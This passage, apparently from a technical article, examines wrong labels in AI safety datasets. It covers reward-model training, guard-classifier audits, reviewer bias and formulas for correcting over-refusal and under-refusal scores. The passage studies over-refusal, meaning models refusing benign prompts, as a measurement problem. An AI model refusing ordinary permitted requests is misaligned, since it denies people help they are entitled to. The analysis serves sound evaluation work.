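| Llama-3.1-8B, no correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

The corrected reward model clearly reduced compliance with harmful requests. But Pan and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Their judge counted every refusal as safe, and all three test sets contain only attempts to obtain harmful responses, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 1.0. The results can't show whether CleanRM helped the chatbots tell harmful requests from benign ones or only made them refuse more. Running the same chatbots on XSTest's safe prompts would help settle this.

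*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, an earlier method from the same group that doesn't need clean labels. It matches noisy labels to the reward model's own predictions for only a chosen fraction of the data, leaving out the labels that fit worst with the predictions for similar texts. In the CleanRM comparison, SelectiveRM reached an R² of 0.769 on PKU-SafeRLHF and a HarmBench safety score of 0.727 with Qwen3-8B.

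With safety labels, SelectiveRM is vulnerable to biases that annotators share. If annotators label 60% of benign "kill" prompts harmful, the correct labels are in the minority among similar texts. SelectiveRM may then discard them and keep the errors, which would make the reward model more likely to penalise a helpful answer to the Python question.

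## Finding and relabelling wrong labels in training and test sets

A developer can correct the labels instead of changing the loss. The usual procedure is to rank items by how suspicious their labels look, have adjudicators reread the most suspicious ones under the written policy, and retrain on the corrected labels. Test sets need the same review, because a wrong test label can cause a good answer to be scored as a failure, whatever training loss was used.

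### Ranking suspicious labels

The simplest way to rank labels for rereading is by their loss. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a language model and sorted items it had not trained on by the loss on their labels. The items must be new to the model because a wrong label it has memorised gets a low loss. In a set of tweets with 5% wrong part-of-speech labels, rereading the 5% of words with the highest loss would find 66% of the errors, and rereading 10% would find 88%. Adding confident learning made little difference.

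Those errors came from individual annotators. When most crowdworkers made the same mistakes, about 20% of the labels were wrong, and rereading the top-ranked 20% would find only 48% of the errors. As with confident learning, the same problem would arise if most annotators flagged benign "kill" prompts.

Another option is to compare each label with those of similar items, as Zhu and colleagues did in their audit of 11 datasets. A third is to measure a record's influence, meaning its effect on the model's other predictions. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, does this by comparing results with and without the record for every subset of the other data. That would take far too many training runs. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, use a shortcut that needs none:

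1. Show a language model a conversation from HH-RLHF with both responses, and note the probability it gives to the response that annotators chose.
2. Repeat this 15 times, each time adding one similar pair with its label as an example, and average the change in log-probability.
3. Compare the average with those of the record's neighbours, and flag the records at both extremes.

Similar examples make the label less plausible at the low extreme, but they tend to raise its probability at the high extreme because the label was so implausible to begin with.

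For the training split, a judge model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) compared each flagged record with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It judged the flagged record to be the wrong one in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for records picked at random. Measuring influence in the other direction, by how much a record changed the predictions for its neighbours, was no better than random selection at finding errors in this dataset. Plain loss from a partly trained DPO run ranked a confirmed error above another record about 71% of the time, slightly better than the new score's 66%, but a developer has to start training to get it.

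### Telling a hard item from a wrong label

A high loss alone doesn't separate a wrong label, such as "harmful" on the Python question, from a correct label on a hard item, such as a politely worded fraud request. Repeated predictions can help. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had a guard model reason about each WildGuardMix training item four times. It matched the label all four times on 85% of the items. They treated items with two or three matches as difficult, and training again with extra copies of these raised the average F1 by about half a point. That leaves the items with fewer matches as candidates for wrong labels, but a guard model that consistently overlooks polite fraud would also contradict a correct label all four times.

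Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, use a cruder rule to choose examples for training a text generator. They discard the 20% of items with the highest loss as likely anomalies, a cutoff they describe as a heuristic, and call the remaining items with above-average loss "hard but learnable". If only 5% of the labels are wrong, at least three-quarters of the discarded items have correct labels, and many of these may be the disguised requests that are most useful for training a guard model.

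A separate experiment changed the loss so that anomalies formed a distinct high-loss group, then removed that group from the training data. The table gives the guard's F1 and its AUPR, which measures how well its scores rank harmful items above benign ones.

| Test set | F1, original → cleaned | AUPR, original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 → 0.648 | 0.702 → 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 → 0.589 | 0.442 → 0.434 |
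| HarmBench | 0.846 → 0.988 | 1 → 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.829 → 0.867 | 0.899 → 0.931 |

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so its F1 scores imply that the guard flagged about 73% of them before cleaning and 98% after. A guard that flagged every prompt would have scored 1. On the first two test sets, F1 rose while the ranking got slightly worse, so the cleaning probably shifted the guard's threshold. Moving the threshold directly might have raised F1 as much. Only the WildGuard results show a better ranking.

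In Song and colleagues' DPO run, the model learned hard records slowly and moved away from wrongly labelled ones, which suggests another difference between hard and wrong labels. After 100 steps, the loss was almost the same on the flagged records that the judge had cleared and the records it had confirmed as errors. By step 1,200, the loss had fallen to 0.62 on the cleared records and risen to 0.95 on the confirmed errors. There were signs of this at step 100, when the next update would increase the loss on 56.7% of the confirmed errors and 44.9% of the cleared records. The two groups overlap far too much to show whether any single label is wrong.

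An adjudicator therefore has to read the item and apply the policy. Adjudicators also need a third verdict, like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, for items that the policy doesn't settle. A developer can then change the labels that adjudicators overturn, keep the ones they uphold even when the loss is high, and set the undecided items aside.

### Relabelled training data

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, relabelled the data for a guard that covers toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). Their initial checks had shown that many labels in public datasets came from keyword tagging. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain and label every item and checked samples of its proposed changes by hand.

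Gemini changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from violation to acceptable and only 341 from acceptable to violation. If Gemini's labels are correct and the published class counts describe the data after relabelling, the original labels marked about 36% of acceptable items as violations (ρ_b) and about 1.6% of violations as acceptable (ρ_h). Under class-conditional noise, a guard trained on the original labels would flag any item whose probability of being a violation (η) is above 0.23.

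Gemini proposed changing 2,104 image labels from violation to acceptable and 1,353 from acceptable to violation. The team kept every original violation label, so it allowed only the second kind of change. If Gemini's labels are correct, all the remaining errors are acceptable images labelled as violations.

The trained guard beat several others on text, with 97.5% accuracy on toxicity compared with WildGuard's 94.0%. But Gemini relabelled both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures how well each guard reproduces Gemini's labels. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison for this reason, although their own guard had learned from the same labels. They also didn't train a guard on the original labels, so we can't tell how much the relabelling helped.

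Song and colleagues made that comparison for HH-RLHF by training the same 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on four versions of the data. They then measured how often each resulting model correctly ranked the two responses in a pair, using a test set with the judge's corrections.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 69.57% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without a judge | 69.71% |
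| Reversed labels flipped, other confirmed errors deleted | 69.77% |

A second run with flipped labels reached 69.48%. In runs continued from a shared checkpoint, with five random seeds for each version, flipping labels raised accuracy by only 0.15 points on average. The gain was larger, 3.6 points, on the 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had reversed, but the same judge had also corrected the training data.

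Small gains are unsurprising, because the audit probably missed most of the errors. If the 14.9% error rate among random records holds throughout the training split, about 24,000 records are wrong by the judge's standard, and the audit found 3,873. The study did not measure refusals.

### Reviews of test sets

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small guard models from the company Astroware AI, trained on synthetic prompts generated from a written "constitution" of safety rules. The team reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard's output differed from the label in an English benchmark. Under the constitution, the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases, the guard was wrong in 648, and 41 were too ambiguous to settle.

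Of the apparent false negatives, where the benchmark label was "harmful" and the guard predicted "safe", 77% were mislabelled, compared with 3% of the apparent false positives. The prompts mislabelled as harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting the labels cut the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

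These percentages are shares of the guard's failures, not ρ_b and ρ_h, and symmetric noise can produce a similar contrast in a mostly benign test set. For example, if a test set has 9,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts, 2% of each are mislabelled, and a guard errs on 5% of each independently of the labelling errors, then about 78% of its apparent misses but only 4% of its apparent false alarms are mislabelled prompts. Judging by the guard's reported precision and recall, the actual test set appears to have closer to two benign prompts for each harmful one, so imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole contrast.

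However, that ratio casts doubt on the new false-alarm rate. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the improvement almost entirely to the relabelled prompts, which enlarge the benign group. With two benign prompts for each harmful one, adding them would lower the rate only to about 4.1%. Averaging across benchmarks may account for the rest of the drop.

As in the CourtGuard audit, some of the changed labels may reflect a different policy rather than annotators' mistakes. The guard was also trained on data built on the constitution, so using the constitution as the standard favours the guard.

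Song and colleagues used three judges to audit the HH-RLHF test split, flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs, and matched each flagged pair with a contradicting neighbour. In one flagged record, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The annotator preferred a reply suggesting a test drive to one that advised against driving if drunk and offered to call a car.

Gemini confirmed errors in 191 distinct records, some of which were neighbours rather than flagged records. At least two judges confirmed 118 of these errors, and all three confirmed 38. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2%.

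The judges often disagreed about which labels were wrong, so the figure of 191 depends heavily on the choice of judge. Any two judges agreed on 60–68% of the comparisons, while independent verdicts at the same rates would agree on 53–57%. Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strictness, but if the judges had differed only in strictness, every error the strictest one listed would also be on the others' lists, and any two judges would agree at least 87% of the time.

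The 38 unanimous cases are more convincing. Three other language models rejected the human label on 87–95% of them, compared with 35–39% across the whole test split. However, language models may share biases, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

### Errors made by reviewers

Reviewers also raise false alarms and miss violations, so relabelling can replace one bias with another. In the *Protect* text data, Gemini corrected 341 missed violations. If it raised no false alarms but missed 5% of the harmful items that were originally labelled correctly, it would also have turned about 1,100 correct violation labels into misses. With no false alarms, relabelling would reduce the total number of misses only if Gemini's miss rate on those items were below about 1.6%.

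Reviewing only one model's failures introduces another bias. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts labelled "harmful", but 100 of them are benign. Two equally good guards, A and B, each miss 50 of the 900 harmful prompts and correctly pass 60 of the 100 benign ones, though not the same 60. A perfect reviewer then rereads A's failures and relabels the 60 benign prompts that A passed.

| Miss rate | Guard A | Guard B |
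|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| After a review of A's failures | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Correct labels | 5.6% | 5.6% |

If the guards' verdicts on the benign prompts are independent, B flagged 24 of the 60 relabelled prompts, and those flags now count as false alarms. A also flagged 40 benign prompts that were mislabelled as harmful, but nobody reread them because A's verdicts matched the labels. Chong and colleagues similarly warn that when a model chooses which benchmark labels to recheck, the cleaned benchmark may favour models like it. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives corrected scores only for its own guards, and its comparison with competitors uses the original labels.

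Blind review removes part of the bias. Reviewers see the item and the policy, but not the original label, the model's verdict or the reason for choosing the item. In the HH-RLHF audit, by contrast, the judge saw which response the annotator had preferred.

Random controls show how often reviewers overturn labels in general. In the HH-RLHF test split, the judge found the label wrong in 31.5% of the flagged records, but also in 18.4% of random ones. Without the random sample, a reader might credit the flagging method with the whole 31.5%. For a guard, the controls should include items on which its verdict matched the label, because reviewing them would reveal some of the 40 wrong labels left in the example.

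A majority vote among several adjudicators can correct one person's mistake. If each wrongly overturns 5% of correct labels, independently of the others, a majority of three will overturn only 0.7%. Requiring unanimity overturns even fewer correct labels but leaves more wrong ones in place. If each adjudicator recognises 80% of wrong labels, all three will recognise only 51%. The 38 unanimous cases in HH-RLHF may therefore be a considerable undercount.

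*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) used three language models from different companies to label 32,460 items for the benchmark GuardZoo. The team accepted the labels for the 20,133 items on which all three models agreed, including on the category of harm, and sent the other 12,327 to human annotators. This concentrates human effort on disputed items, but mistakes that all three models share enter the benchmark unless someone also checks a sample of the unanimous labels.

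Human reviewers need checking too. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier crowdsourced check of film-review labels and found that some workers answered implausibly fast. Extra quality controls raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.13 to 0.46.

### What test errors do to refusal scores

Suppose an over-refusal test contains 1,000 prompts labelled "benign", but 50 of them are actually harmful. A model that refuses 2% of truly benign prompts and 95% of harmful ones will refuse, on average, 19 of the 950 benign prompts and 47.5 of the 50 harmful ones. Its measured over-refusal rate will be about 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

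The error can also reverse a ranking. A second model refuses 3% of benign prompts and 60% of harmful ones, so it is worse than the first on both. But it refuses only 58.5 of the 1,000 prompts on average, so its score of 5.9% looks better than the first model's 6.7%.

If b is the share of "benign" labels that are wrong, and R_b and R_h are the refusal rates on truly benign and truly harmful prompts, then:

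observed refusal rate = (1 − b)R_b + bR_h

A developer who has audited the test set and measured R_h separately can solve this equation for R_b. In the example, (0.0665 − 0.05 × 0.95)/0.95 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

Wrong "harmful" labels distort under-refusal scores in the same way. If 100 of 1,000 prompts labelled "harmful" are benign, the first model complies with 45 harmful prompts and 98 benign ones, so its under-refusal score is 14.3% instead of 5%.

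A refusal score also depends on whoever or whatever decides which responses are refusals. The sensitivity of this refusal judge is the share of real refusals that it detects, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unmarked. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, recovers the true rate:

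true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge marks 12% of responses as refusals, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected rate is 0.09/0.92, or 9.8%. This comes from taking the earlier formula for η̃ and solving it for η, with a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%. In 1,000 responses with 98 real refusals, the judge would detect about 93 of them and wrongly mark about 27 of the other 902 responses, for a total of 120, or 12%.

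When refusals are uncommon, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. If specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the same 12% would correspond to a true rate of 7.8%. At a specificity of 97%, a model with an observed rate of 2% would have a corrected rate of −1.1%, so either the specificity estimate is too low for that model or chance has affected the count.

A refusal judge's specificity can also differ between models. Chehbouni and colleagues' phrase search counted some of GPT-2's confused apologies as refusals, and a model that rarely apologises would trigger fewer of these errors. If specificity is 97% for one model and 92% for another, and both truly refuse 9.8% of the time, their observed rates will be 12% and 16.5%. A developer therefore needs to check the judge against human readings of each model's responses.

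Both corrections may apply to the same score. If 5% of the "benign" prompts are harmful and the model refuses 95% of those, correct refusals account for 4.75 percentage points of the 9.8%. Removing them and dividing by the share of prompts that are benign gives (0.098 − 0.0475)/0.95, so a reported over-refusal rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.3%.
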